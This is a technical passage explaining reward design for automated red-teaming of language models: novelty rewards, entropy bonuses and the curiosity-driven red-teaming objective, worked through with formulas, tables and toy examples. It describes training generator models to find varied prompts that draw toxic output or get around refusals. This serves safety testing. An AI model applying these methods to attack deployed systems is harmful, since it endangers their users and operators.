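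The formula also adds up the similarities without dividing by their number. With 40,000 past test cases and an average similarity of 0.2, the penalty would be 8,000, against a success score of at most 1. As with the Self-BLEU term, the published weight of 1 suits an average but not a sum, so Hong and colleagues probably meant an average of ordinary cosine similarities. (They describe the term as lying between 0 and 1, but even the average can be negative, down to −1.)

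Later papers use the unsquared lengths but differ on whether to sum or average the similarities. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) sums them, while Zhao and colleagues describe the original reward as an average and analyse it in that form. The choice affects how strong the penalty is relative to the success score, but not which of two candidates counts as more novel, since at any moment the sum is the average multiplied by the size of the history.

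### Why the average stops responding

Suppose that every vector has length 1, and write $u$ for the vector of the new test case and $u_1, \dots, u_N$ for those in the history. The averaged reward is then

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u\cdot u_i = -\,u\cdot m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i.$$

The reward depends on the history only through its mean vector, $m$. It is highest when a test case's embedding points directly away from $m$, so the policy has a single target.

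That target barely moves. When a test case with vector $v$ joins the history, the new mean is

$$m' = m + \frac{v - m}{N+1}.$$

Neither $v$ nor $m$ is longer than 1, so adding $v$ moves the mean by at most $2/(N+1)$. Halfway through a training run like those of Zhao and colleagues, the history would hold 256,000 test cases. Even adding a batch of 256 identical ones would then move the mean by at most 0.002.

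Zhao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing two nearly identical consecutive test cases, with cosine similarity $1-\varepsilon$. They assume that both are about equally similar to the earlier test cases. If $t$ test cases preceded the first, the reward changes by between $(\varepsilon-2)/(t+1)$ and $\varepsilon/(t+1)$ from the first to the second, and both limits approach zero as $t$ grows. Near-copies are also likely, because one policy-gradient update changes the policy only slightly. Once the policy generates an outlier, a test case very unlike the rest of the history, near-copies of it receive almost the same reward.

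They also plotted the embeddings from training runs in two dimensions. The test cases from curiosity-driven red-teaming extended mostly in one direction, as this argument predicts, while those from DiveR-CT covered the plane more evenly. However, the two methods also differ in ways other than this reward, and a two-dimensional plot shows only part of a 384-dimensional space.

The same formula has a second weakness. If half the embeddings in the history point one way and half point the opposite way, $m$ is zero, so every test case gets a reward of 0, whether it is an exact copy of an old one or about something new.

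In the full method, the Self-BLEU term still penalises exact copies of an outlier. The damage is greatest when the policy rewords the outlier each time, which the embedding term was supposed to penalise.

Limiting the history would keep the average more responsive. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this for the curiosity-driven red-teaming baseline in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They compared each test case only with those from the last ten batches, so a new batch makes up about a tenth of the average however long training has lasted. As with a limited window for Self-BLEU, older test cases no longer count.

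### Comparing only with the nearest neighbours

Zhao and colleagues keep the full history but average over only the $k$ past test cases most similar to the new one:

$$B_{\text{sem}}(x) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{N}_k(x)} \cos(x, x').$$

$\mathcal{N}_k(x)$ is the set of these *nearest neighbours*, and in their main experiments $k$ is 16.

Suppose the history holds 1,000 vectors that all point the same way, and the policy repeatedly generates a candidate whose vector points the opposite way. Each copy is added to the history. If the reward uses the average over the whole history, the next copy after $j$ copies has a reward of $(1000-j)/(1000+j)$. If it uses only the 16 nearest neighbours, each copy displaces one of the original vectors from the average, so the reward is $(16-2j)/16$ until copies fill all 16 places.

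| Copies in the history | Whole history | 16 nearest | Single nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.88 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0.98 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0.97 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 333 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Real sentences rarely have opposite vectors, but the two rewards also differ in milder cases. If every vector in the history is at right angles to the candidate's, adding ten copies of the candidate to the history lowers the averaged reward from 0 to −0.01 and the 16-neighbour reward from 0 to −0.63.

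Zhao and colleagues prove the general result that after $k$ near-copies in a row, the neighbours of the next one are all near-copies, and its reward is close to the minimum however large the history is.

The choice of $k$ determines how much the penalty depends on how often the policy has generated similar test cases. With $k=1$, a test case generated once, long ago, penalises similar new ones as much as a thousand copies would. With $k=16$, the penalty grows over the first 16 copies and then stays the same.

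The nearest-neighbour reward also takes more computation and memory, because the program must store every embedding and search through them for each test case. The averaged reward needs only the running mean $m$, which is a single vector.

### What the ablation found

Zhao and colleagues compared three values of $k$ within DiveR-CT. A constraint kept the success rate of all three versions at 68 or 69 per cent, so differences in success do not explain the differences in diversity. The table gives averages over three training runs, and higher values mean more diversity on every measure.

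| | $k=1$ | $k=16$ | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding distance | 0.388 | 0.391 | 0.411 |
| Vendi score, embeddings | 0.113 | 0.123 | 0.117 |
| Vendi score, n-grams | 0.899 | 0.964 | 0.896 |
| One minus Self-BLEU | 0.837 | 0.834 | 0.792 |

The *Vendi score* estimates how many distinct items a sample contains. Its basic form ranges from 1, if all the items are the same, to the sample size, if they have nothing in common. The published values are below 1, so they are presumably divided by the sample size. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a score of 0.123 would then correspond to about 123 distinct meanings.

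Comparing with the whole history gave the highest mean distance but did worse than $k=16$ on the other three measures. Zhao and colleagues point out that this version optimises mean distance. Like the averaged reward, mean distance can also miss repeated meanings. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine similarity over all pairs in a set, including each text paired with itself, equals the squared length of the mean vector, $\|m\|^2$. A set of two opposite meanings, each repeated 500 times, has a mean vector of zero and therefore the same mean distance as 1,000 vectors spread evenly in all directions. The Vendi score would count about two distinct items in the first set and far more in the second.

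The evidence for 16 neighbours is modest. The embedding-based Vendi scores for $k=16$ and the whole history differ by less than either score's standard error (0.012 and 0.009, respectively). A single neighbour also did about as well as 16 on Self-BLEU and mean distance, though it had the lowest embedding-based Vendi score of the three settings.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the 16-neighbour reward in curiosity-driven red-teaming. With the weight on success unchanged, the success rate fell from 69 to 48 per cent, so they compared the result with a version of the original method that had a similar success rate, 44 per cent. The new reward did better on all four measures, including mean distance (0.387 against 0.355) and the embedding-based Vendi score (0.102 against 0.083). This is better evidence for the nearest-neighbour reward than the two-dimensional plots, because the rest of the method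 stayed almost the same.

### Comparing within a batch

The rewards so far use a general-purpose encoder to compare test cases with a stored history. In the earlier *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead compared test cases within the same batch, using the target model's own embeddings. Their reward was the success score plus a term based on the cosine distances between those embeddings. When the target was a version of GPT-3, whose internal activations they could not access, they used a separate OpenAI encoder.

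Hong and colleagues describe this term as rewarding diversity in the target's *responses*. They object that a policy can earn it by returning to old test cases that provoke varied answers. That is a fair criticism of a reward on responses, but Casper and colleagues state that they embed the generated prompts. If Hong and colleagues' baseline follows their description, it tests a different reward from the one Casper and colleagues used.

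A comparison within the batch penalises duplicates immediately, including those that a stored history can miss. But it doesn't cover earlier batches, so a policy could write the same varied batch at every step and keep the full reward.

Casper and colleagues tested the diversity term by removing it. In an experiment on toxic text, the red-team model then wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none drew a toxic response. With the term, 31 per cent of responses were toxic on average over two runs. In a second experiment, on false statements, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical without the term. Rewarding diversity clearly helped, and in the first experiment it also drew more toxic responses, but the researchers still observed some collapse with the term in place.

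### Removing the topic from the comparison

An ordinary embedding mixes what a test case asks for with how it asks. Beutel and colleagues wanted to reward variety only in how it asks. Their system first generates a varied list of attack goals, each with an example prompt, and the red-team model then makes several attempts at the same goal. To avoid penalising successive attempts for sharing a goal, the reward compares them after removing the directions in the embedding space that represent goals.

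1. The encoder turns the example prompt for every goal in the batch into a vector. These vectors, $g_1, \dots, g_n$, span the *goal subspace*, which contains every vector that a weighted sum of them can produce.
2. A standard procedure called QR decomposition replaces them with vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another that span the same subspace. These form the columns of a matrix $Q$.
3. The projection matrix $P = Q(Q^\top Q)^{-1}Q^\top$ maps any vector to the part of it that lies in the goal subspace. Because of how step 2 builds $Q$, the middle factor is the identity matrix and $P$ is simply $QQ^\top$.
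4. Subtracting that part from the embedding of a test case leaves its style vector, $\phi_{\text{style}}(x) = \phi(x) - P\phi(x)$.
5. The diversity score of attempt $x_T$ is one minus its similarity to the closest earlier attempt at the same goal:

$$r = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(x_T)\big).$$

6. The program subtracts the batch average from $r$, divides by roughly the standard deviation and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An attempt of average novelty gets 0.5, so novelty counts relative to the rest of the batch.

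The maximum in step 5 makes this a nearest-neighbour reward with $k=1$. Comparing against only the closest match is reasonable because the history contains at most four earlier attempts during training.

A toy encoder with four dimensions shows the effect. Suppose that the first dimension represents cooking rice, the second mending a tyre, the third a teacher's explanation and the fourth a short story. The goal examples lie along the first two dimensions, so the projection sets those two to zero. Take three test cases:

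- A: "As a teacher, explain how to cook rice", with vector (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0).
- B: "Write a story in which somebody cooks rice", with vector (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6).
- C: "As a teacher, explain how to mend a tyre", with vector (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Pair | Topic | Tactic | Ordinary cosine | Cosine after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | same | different | 0.64 | 0 |
| A and C | different | same | 0.36 | 1 |

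The two rice prompts are the closer pair under ordinary cosine similarity. After the projection, they have nothing in common, while the two teacher prompts are identical. Both results are valid, since a developer looking for new kinds of failure would care about topics, and one looking for new ways around a refusal would care about tactics.

Real embeddings do not separate goal and style into distinct directions as neatly as the projection requires. The example prompts also have a style, which the projection removes along with their goals. It removes more of the space as the number of goals grows, and with as many independent goal vectors as the encoder has dimensions, nothing would remain to compare. In experiments by Beutel and colleagues, the change had roughly the intended effect, raising diversity of style and leaving overall diversity about the same.

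Beutel and colleagues found that, even with the topic removed, the red-team model could easily raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, much as padding lowers a Self-BLEU score. They therefore added a penalty for length.

### How the encoder changes the result

The toy example assumed that topic influenced the embedding more than tactic did. With real attack prompts, tactic can have more influence. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found this in *RedTopic* when they scored sets of prompts from existing collections. Some sets put many harmful topics into one fixed template, and others used many templates for one topic. They compared Self-BLEU, a sentence encoder and three *guard models*, which are language models trained to recognise harmful prompts and responses. The guard models encoded each prompt together with its response. The table averages the published scores over three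 sets of each kind, and the last column shows a set that varied both topic and template. Higher scores mean more diversity.

| | One template, many topics | Many templates, one topic | Many of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus Self-BLEU | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Sentence encoder | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| DuoGuard | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

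The sentence encoder gave higher scores for a change of template than for a change of topic, just as Self-BLEU did. This makes sense if the template supplies most of the words, because the embedding represents the whole text. Llama Guard 3 gave clearly higher scores for a change of topic. The other two guard models scored the two changes almost equally on average, so training an encoder to detect harm doesn't guarantee that it will separate topics.

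A policy rewarded through the sentence encoder could therefore earn more by putting an old request in a new story than by making a new request. The new request would earn more if the reward used Llama Guard 3 instead. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* makes the related criticism that attacks with diverse embeddings may not be diverse in style or risk category.

Ding and colleagues also tested possible encoders on a mixture of prompts from many categories of harm, which ought to be more diverse than the prompts from any one category. The mixture scored highest with Llama Guard 3, but not with CLIP, an encoder trained to match captions with images. The test is useful, but it favours an encoder that already distinguishes those categories, and it provides no evidence that the encoder would recognise other kinds of harm.

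Diversity scores from different encoders are not comparable, since the same set can score 0.04 with one and 0.41 with another. Even with one encoder, the score rises with the number of neighbours, $k$, because the average then includes more distant ones. Ding and colleagues observed this rise, but their comparison between methods gave the same result for every $k$ they tried.

Negation is a harder case, and neither the papers that proposed these rewards nor Ding and colleagues tested it. "Explain how to cook rice" and "do not explain how to cook rice" are opposite requests, but they share a topic and most of their words, and sentence encoders commonly place such pairs close together. Self-BLEU has a similar problem, giving the second sentence a score of 0.61 when the first is the only reference. In red-teaming the two can be quite different tests, because the first checks whether the target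 will give the explanation and the second checks whether it obeys an instruction not to. A policy that has already written the first would probably receive little novelty reward for the second from either term.

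## The entropy bonus: randomness without memory

The entropy bonus depends only on the policy's current probability distribution, whereas self-BLEU and embedding similarity compare a new test case with earlier ones. Researchers have used entropy bonuses since 1991, mostly in robotics and games. Hong and colleagues note that prominent work on training language models by reinforcement learning has rarely included one.

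### Entropy as an average reward

The *entropy* of the policy for an input $z$ is

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid z)) = -\sum_x \pi(x \mid z)\log \pi(x \mid z).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. For $N$ possible test cases, entropy ranges from 0, when the policy always writes the same one, to $\log N$, when it chooses evenly among them.

Curiosity-driven red-teaming adds $-\lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z)$ to the reward for each test case, where $\lambda_E$ is the weight of the bonus. Since the policy writes $x$ with probability $\pi(x \mid z)$, the average bonus is

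$$\sum_x \pi(x \mid z)\,\big(-\lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z)\big) = \lambda_E\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid z)).$$

The earlier policy generates questions about a day off, a meal for a friend and the time with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The values of $-\log \pi$ are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.92, and their weighted average is the entropy, 0.94 nats. The rarest question gets the largest bonus, which shrinks if the policy generates that question more often.

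### The drawn text and the whole distribution

Many implementations compute entropy separately at each token position $t$, over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \pi(v \mid z, x_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid z, x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. Added up over the positions and averaged over the texts that the policy writes, these values give the entropy of the whole text. Training logs usually show the average per token instead, which is a different quantity, as Yu, Li and Wu (2026) stress in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*.

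*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training models to reason, explains how the two forms treat a confident error. Suppose that after "how to cook" the policy gives "rice" a probability of 0.90, "pasta" 0.06 and "lentils" 0.04, and that all three test cases fail. Before weighting, the bonus on the drawn word is 0.11 for "rice", 2.81 for "pasta" and 3.22 for "lentils". "Rice", the confident error, therefore gets the lowest reward of the three, and training makes it rarer. The per-token entropy is 0.39 whichever word the policy draws, so with that form all three failures get the same reward.

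A per-token bonus also affects "rice", because its gradient lowers the probability of an overconfident choice whether or not the policy has just drawn it. At a single position, a per-token bonus and a bonus on the whole text produce the same update on average. They differ in which samples provide the signal and in how they treat the rest of the text. A bonus on the whole text also rewards an early word for leading to positions with many possible continuations, while a per-token bonus usually takes the preceding words as given. Both forms reduce the bonus as much for a confident success as for an equally confident error.

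Dai and colleagues worried that a bonus for improbable text would encourage bad text, so they capped it at a fraction of the original reward and reduced its weight during training. This cap would be a problem in red-teaming, because a failed test case that scores exactly 0 would get no bonus, and unusual failures would earn no more than confident ones.

They also divide the bonus by the number of tokens. Hong and colleagues' formula does not, so, taken literally, it favours longer test cases. At 3 nats per token and $\lambda_E = 0.01$, a 10-token test case gets a bonus of 0.3 and a 30-token one gets 0.9, almost as much as the reward for a complete success.

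### The best policy under the combined reward

The KL penalty already contains some entropy. Expanding the logarithm in its definition gives

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_x \pi(x)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x),$$

so the penalty rewards randomness and also rewards text that is probable under the reference model. (The input $z$ is left out here to shorten the formulas.) An entropy bonus strengthens only the first part. The best policy for the success score, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus together follows in three steps.

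1. Let $V(x)$ again be the average success score $R(y)$ for test case $x$, and write $\tau = \beta + \lambda_E$. Collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\big[V(x) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) - \tau\log\pi(x)\big].$$

2. Define a new policy, with $Z$ as the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(x)}{\beta+\lambda_E}\right).$$

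3. Substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \tau\log Z - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the same argument for the KL penalty alone. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the version with separate weights for the two parts of the penalty.

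Hong and colleagues used $\beta = 0.001$ and $\lambda_E = 0.01$. The table shows how the bonus changes the best policy's preference between two test cases. In the first two rows, the test cases are equally probable under the reference model, and in the third they are equally successful.

| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Success score higher by 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
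| Success score higher by 0.1 | about $10^{43}$ to 1 | 8,900 to 1 |
| A million times more probable under the reference model | 1,000,000 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Exponent of the reference probability | 1 | 0.09 |

Without the entropy bonus, the KL penalty is too weak to stop the policy from putting almost all its probability on test cases that succeed only slightly more often than others. With the bonus, the policy can spread its probability across test cases that succeed about equally often, as intended.

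The drawback is visible in the last two rows. An exponent of 0.09 flattens the reference model's probabilities almost completely, which removes most of the advantage that sensible language has over nonsense. Suppose that at every position the reference model gives ten sensible tokens 99 per cent of the probability and spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly over 50,000 others, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. After these probabilities are raised to the power 0.09 and rescaled, the ten sensible tokens together have less than 0.1 per cent.

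The success score works against this, because a score of 1 instead of 0 multiplies a text's weight by about $3 \times 10^{39}$. But this factor applies only once per text, while in this example the nonsense gains a factor of about 1,500 with every token. In texts longer than 12 tokens, failed nonsense outweighs all the sensible texts combined, even if every sensible text succeeds.

Real training doesn't end at this optimum. The derivation leaves out any separate gibberish penalty and the novelty rewards, which have no fixed optimum because they change whenever the history grows. Finite training may also stop short of the optimum, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, moves in small steps and rarely samples the nonsense that the formula favours. In the instruction-following experiments, which did include a gibberish penalty, Hong and colleagues found that most of the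 generated text was not gibberish. They also see an advantage in the weaker pull towards the reference model, since the policy no longer has to imitate it so closely.

### High entropy without variety

A policy that chooses evenly among 50 fixed prompts has an entropy of $\log 50$, or 3.91 nats, however often it repeats them. In a run of 40,000 test cases, it would write each prompt about 800 times and receive the same entropy bonus every time, 0.039 at the published weight. But the novelty rewards for these prompts would fall as copies accumulate in the history. Adding a fifty-first prompt that succeeds equally often would raise the average entropy bonus by only 0.0002.

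A policy can also have low entropy and produce a varied history. If it writes one test case with certainty and switches to a different one after each update, its entropy is zero after every update, but it may write thousands of different test cases over the run. For this reason, Hong and colleagues describe novelty rewards as memory-dependent and entropy bonuses as memory-independent.

Nor does entropy take account of meaning. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over 5,000 paraphrases of the question about cooking rice has an entropy of 8.52 nats, more than twice that of the policy with 50 prompts, even if those 50 are about entirely different subjects. Yu and colleagues give a formula that separates the two kinds of variety. They developed it for correct solutions to mathematical problems, but it works for any way of sorting texts into strategies $S$:

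$$H(x) = H(S) + \mathbb{E}_S\big[H(x \mid S)\big].$$

The first term measures the spread over strategies, and the second measures the average spread of texts within a strategy. With four equally likely strategies and 1,000 equally likely wordings of each, the terms are 1.39 and 6.91 nats, or 8.29 in total after rounding. If the policy drops three strategies and writes 4,000 equally likely wordings of the fourth, the terms are 0 and 8.29, so the entropy bonus is the same. This could explain why the entropy bonus in AdvGRPO changed the wording of the test cases more than their framing.

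A model's remaining entropy can also be concentrated in its failures. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six reinforcement-learning objectives and compared the per-token entropy of successful and failed answers. The failed answers had higher entropy in all 12 trained models. The number of distinct correct strategies fell during training in every case where they could measure it. They ran each configuration only once and studied mathematical solutions rather than attack prompts, but the result shows that a loss of variety among successes can go unnoticed when only overall entropy is measured.

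### Raising the temperature instead

Temperature is a simpler way to make a policy more random. The program divides the model's raw scores for the next token, the *logits*, by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities, which amounts to

$$\pi_T(v \mid z, x_{<t}) \propto \pi(v \mid z, x_{<t})^{1/T}.$$

At a temperature of $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, temperature acts when the model generates text, while an entropy bonus changes the training objective. Training that rewards only success still favours a narrow policy at a high temperature, because the model can cancel a temperature of 2 by learning logits twice as large. An entropy bonus makes the narrow policy less rewarding.

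Temperature also acts on one token at a time, so it can reverse the ranking of whole texts. Suppose a text begins with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A, one continuation has a probability of 0.7 and nine others share the remaining 0.3 equally, while B has only one continuation. The most probable text starts with A and has a probability of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for the text that starts with B. At $T = 2$, their probabilities are 0.19 and 0.45. The first text becomes less probable than the second because the higher temperature spreads probability more evenly over the ten continuations of A.

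The formula for $\pi^*$ applies to whole texts instead. It takes each text's probability under the best policy for the KL penalty alone, raises it to the power $\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)$ and rescales, so the texts keep the same ranking. Slocum and colleagues call the inverse of this exponent the *global temperature*, which is 11 at the published red-teaming weights.

They tested global temperatures up to 11 in preference learning, which trains a model on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. A conventionally trained model produced almost entirely incoherent text at ordinary temperatures above 1.5. Models trained at high global temperatures also lost quality, but never produced mostly nonsense. For all nine combinations of a diversity measure with a quality measure, the new method gave a better trade-off than ordinary temperature.

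This is good evidence for controlling randomness over whole texts, but it doesn't show that a global temperature of 11 is safe in red-teaming. The models learned from a fixed set of written answers, so training never rewarded them for exploring nonsense. Training also used $\beta = 0.1$, a hundred times the red-teaming value. Hong and colleagues found that in red-teaming, a higher temperature helped less than novelty rewards did.

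### Entropy collapse

Since 2025, many papers have studied *entropy collapse*, a sharp fall in entropy in models trained to solve mathematical and programming problems. verl's *Recipe* (2025), in which Cui, Zhang and colleagues summarize their paper on the subject, relates performance $R$ to entropy $H$ by the fitted formula $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$. According to this curve, a model gains performance by losing entropy, and performance reaches its maximum of $b - a$ when entropy is zero.

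The mechanism is close to the one in the example of the three questions, where the common question gained fastest. If an update changes the logit of token $v$ by $\Delta z(v)$, the entropy at that position changes by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\, \Delta z(v)\big).$$

Entropy falls when the tokens that are already probable gain most, and rises when a rare token succeeds. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive during training, so entropy kept falling. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the approximation correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between successive checkpoints 95.5 per cent of the time, excluding failed runs. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) similarly proves that rewarding a whole text lowers entropy if the text is already more probable than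 a certain baseline.

An entropy bonus counteracts this process but doesn't remove its cause. It is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform distribution as the reference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such penalties only counteract an objective that still favours collapse, so their weights need careful tuning.

The bonus's weight has proved difficult to tune. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning model, describes trying the same weight on two datasets. Entropy fell on the one containing only mathematics problems but grew too much on the one that mixed mathematics and code. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, describes a run with a constant weight in which entropy held steady for about 200 steps and then fluctuated wildly.

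Several alternatives change the update itself. Cui and colleagues restrict the updates of the few tokens with the highest covariance. This raised the average score on seven mathematical benchmarks by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. The Mistral researchers raised PPO's upper limit on how much an update may increase a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token at 0.50 can rise to 0.60 in one round, but a token at 0.01 can only rise to 0.012, so a looser limit lets rare tokens gain probability faster. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that suitable limits can prevent collapse without an entropy bonus or KL penalty.

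Low entropy is not always harmful, however. One objective in the study by Yu and colleagues drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the two models still solved 61 and 71 per cent of the problems in a standard mathematics test. Across all six objectives, the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. But a model with almost no entropy could do well on such a test and still be nearly useless for red-teaming, which requires many different successful attacks rather than one correct solution to each problem.

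### Short and long outputs

The main objection to a plain entropy bonus is that it rewards any randomness, including words that make no sense in context. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRE* that this matters more in long outputs. If the bonus moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability at each step to invalid tokens, the chance that a text of $T$ tokens contains none of them is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that chance is 97 per cent for 30 tokens but under 2 per cent for 4,096.

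They tested this by varying the maximum length of a small model's answers. On mathematical problems, a mild bonus helped when answers could have 512 tokens, but every weight they tried did harm at 4,096 tokens and above. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, mild bonuses helped at 32 tokens but not at 512. The strongest bonus lowered the model's success rate by 30 percentage points even at 32 tokens and to zero at 512, so keeping outputs short doesn't make a strong bonus safe.

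In their main comparison, which used a mild bonus and two model sizes, the bonus did worse than ordinary PPO in four of six cases. The accuracy differences were all under one percentage point, so a mild bonus is more likely to achieve little than to do harm. Their own method computes entropy only over the most probable tokens that together make up 99 per cent of the probability. It beat PPO in all six cases, by 0.75 to 2.92 points on the mathematical problems and puzzles.

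Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, also attribute the problem to the vocabulary. In Qwen2.5-7B, on average fewer than five of about 152,000 tokens have a probability above one in a million at a given step, and the logarithm in the entropy formula is largest in magnitude for the rest. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of the pressure toward these rare tokens is not the actual update. The difference matters because the bonus changes a token's logit in proportion to $-\pi(v)\,(\log\pi(v) + H)$, which is minute for any single rare token. But the push grows as more probability reaches the rare tokens, which may be why a weak bonus often does almost nothing and a slightly stronger one gets out of control.

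To remedy this, they seek variety between whole outputs. During training, half the prompts contain a random number from a small set. The objective rewards the model for answering consistently when the prompt has a number, and keeps a weaker entropy bonus for prompts without one. Different numbers can then lead to different approaches, without randomness at every word. All four models tested had higher average scores on five mathematical benchmarks than with GRPO, though one improved only from 41.2 to 41.4.

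The case for a plain bonus is stronger in red-teaming than in long reasoning. A one-sentence test case may have 20 tokens, and at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ only 2 per cent of such texts would contain an invalid token. In a simulation with 100,000 possible actions, Shen found that an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when only one or five were. This suggests that a bonus is more likely to help against a target with many weaknesses than against a well-defended one. An odd word that would ruin a calculation also doesn't necessarily ruin an attack. Hong and colleagues noticed that their policy sometimes succeeded against Dolly-v2-7B by leaving its sentences unfinished, because Dolly tended to continue the text instead of following the instruction.

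## The combined objective and its first experiments

Curiosity-driven red-teaming combines the entropy bonus and both novelty rewards in a single objective. It is named after curiosity-driven exploration, a family of reinforcement-learning methods that reward a program for reaching situations new to it. Hong and colleagues treated the search for new test cases as an exploration problem of this kind.

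### The objective

Hong and colleagues add the new terms to the basic objective with fixed weights. In instruction tasks, the full version is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y) + G(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \lambda_B B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x) + \lambda_C B_{\text{Cos}}(x)\big].$$

$G(x)$ is the gibberish penalty, which equals minus the probability that a separate classifier assigns to the test case being gibberish. The other terms are the same as in the earlier sections.

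| Term | Weight | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|
| Success score | 1 | the target's response |
| Gibberish penalty | 1 | the test case alone |
| Self-BLEU reward | 1 | the test case and the history |
| Embedding reward | 1 | the test case and the history |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 | the policy |
| KL penalty | 0.001 | the policy and the reference model |

Hong and colleagues added the gibberish penalty to make the instructions look like something a person would write. MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where some of them worked, gives another reason in its account of the method: the toxicity classifier can mistakenly give nonsense a high score. Every reinforcement-learning method in the instruction tasks used this penalty, so it does not explain the differences between those methods. The text-continuation task did not use it.

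### One training iteration

1. The program draws inputs from a dataset, and the policy continues them to produce a batch of 128 test cases. It draws each token at a temperature of 0.7, from only the most probable tokens that together make up 92 per cent of the probability.
2. The target model responds to each test case.
3. The toxicity classifier rates each response, and in instruction tasks the gibberish classifier rates each test case.
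4. The program compares each test case with the history to calculate the two novelty rewards.
5. It calculates the probability of the test case under the policy and under the reference model, which gives the entropy bonus and the KL penalty, and adds up all the terms.
6. PPO goes over the batch four times to update the policy.
7. The batch joins the history, and the next iteration begins.

The limit in step 1 may help explain why the policy did not drift into the nonsense that the formula for the best policy favours. Very rare tokens fall outside the 92 per cent, so the policy never draws them and is never rewarded for them.

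An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. The policy writes "what would you cook for a friend", which gets a success score of 0.8. The table's first column shows the reward when the sentence is new. The second shows the reward later in training, when the history of 40,000 test cases contains 100 copies and the policy writes the sentence about once in 150 attempts. Both novelty rewards are averages, as Hong and colleagues probably intended.

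| | New sentence | After 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Success score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gibberish penalty | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Self-BLEU reward | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Embedding reward | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| KL penalty | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Total | 0.39 | −0.43 |

The sentence succeeds as often as before, but its total reward is now negative. Most of the drop comes from the Self-BLEU term, and most of the rest comes from the entropy bonus. The embedding term barely changes because 100 copies raise the average similarity to the whole history only from 0.200 to 0.202.

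The published configuration limits rewards to between −10 and 10, which supports reading the embedding reward as an average. If the program had summed the similarities instead, and they averaged 0.2, the total would have passed 10 after about 50 test cases. From the second batch onwards, nearly every test case would have received the same minimum reward, leaving the policy with nothing to learn from.

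### Design of the experiments

The red-team model in all the experiments was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, small even by 2024 standards. It had two kinds of task.

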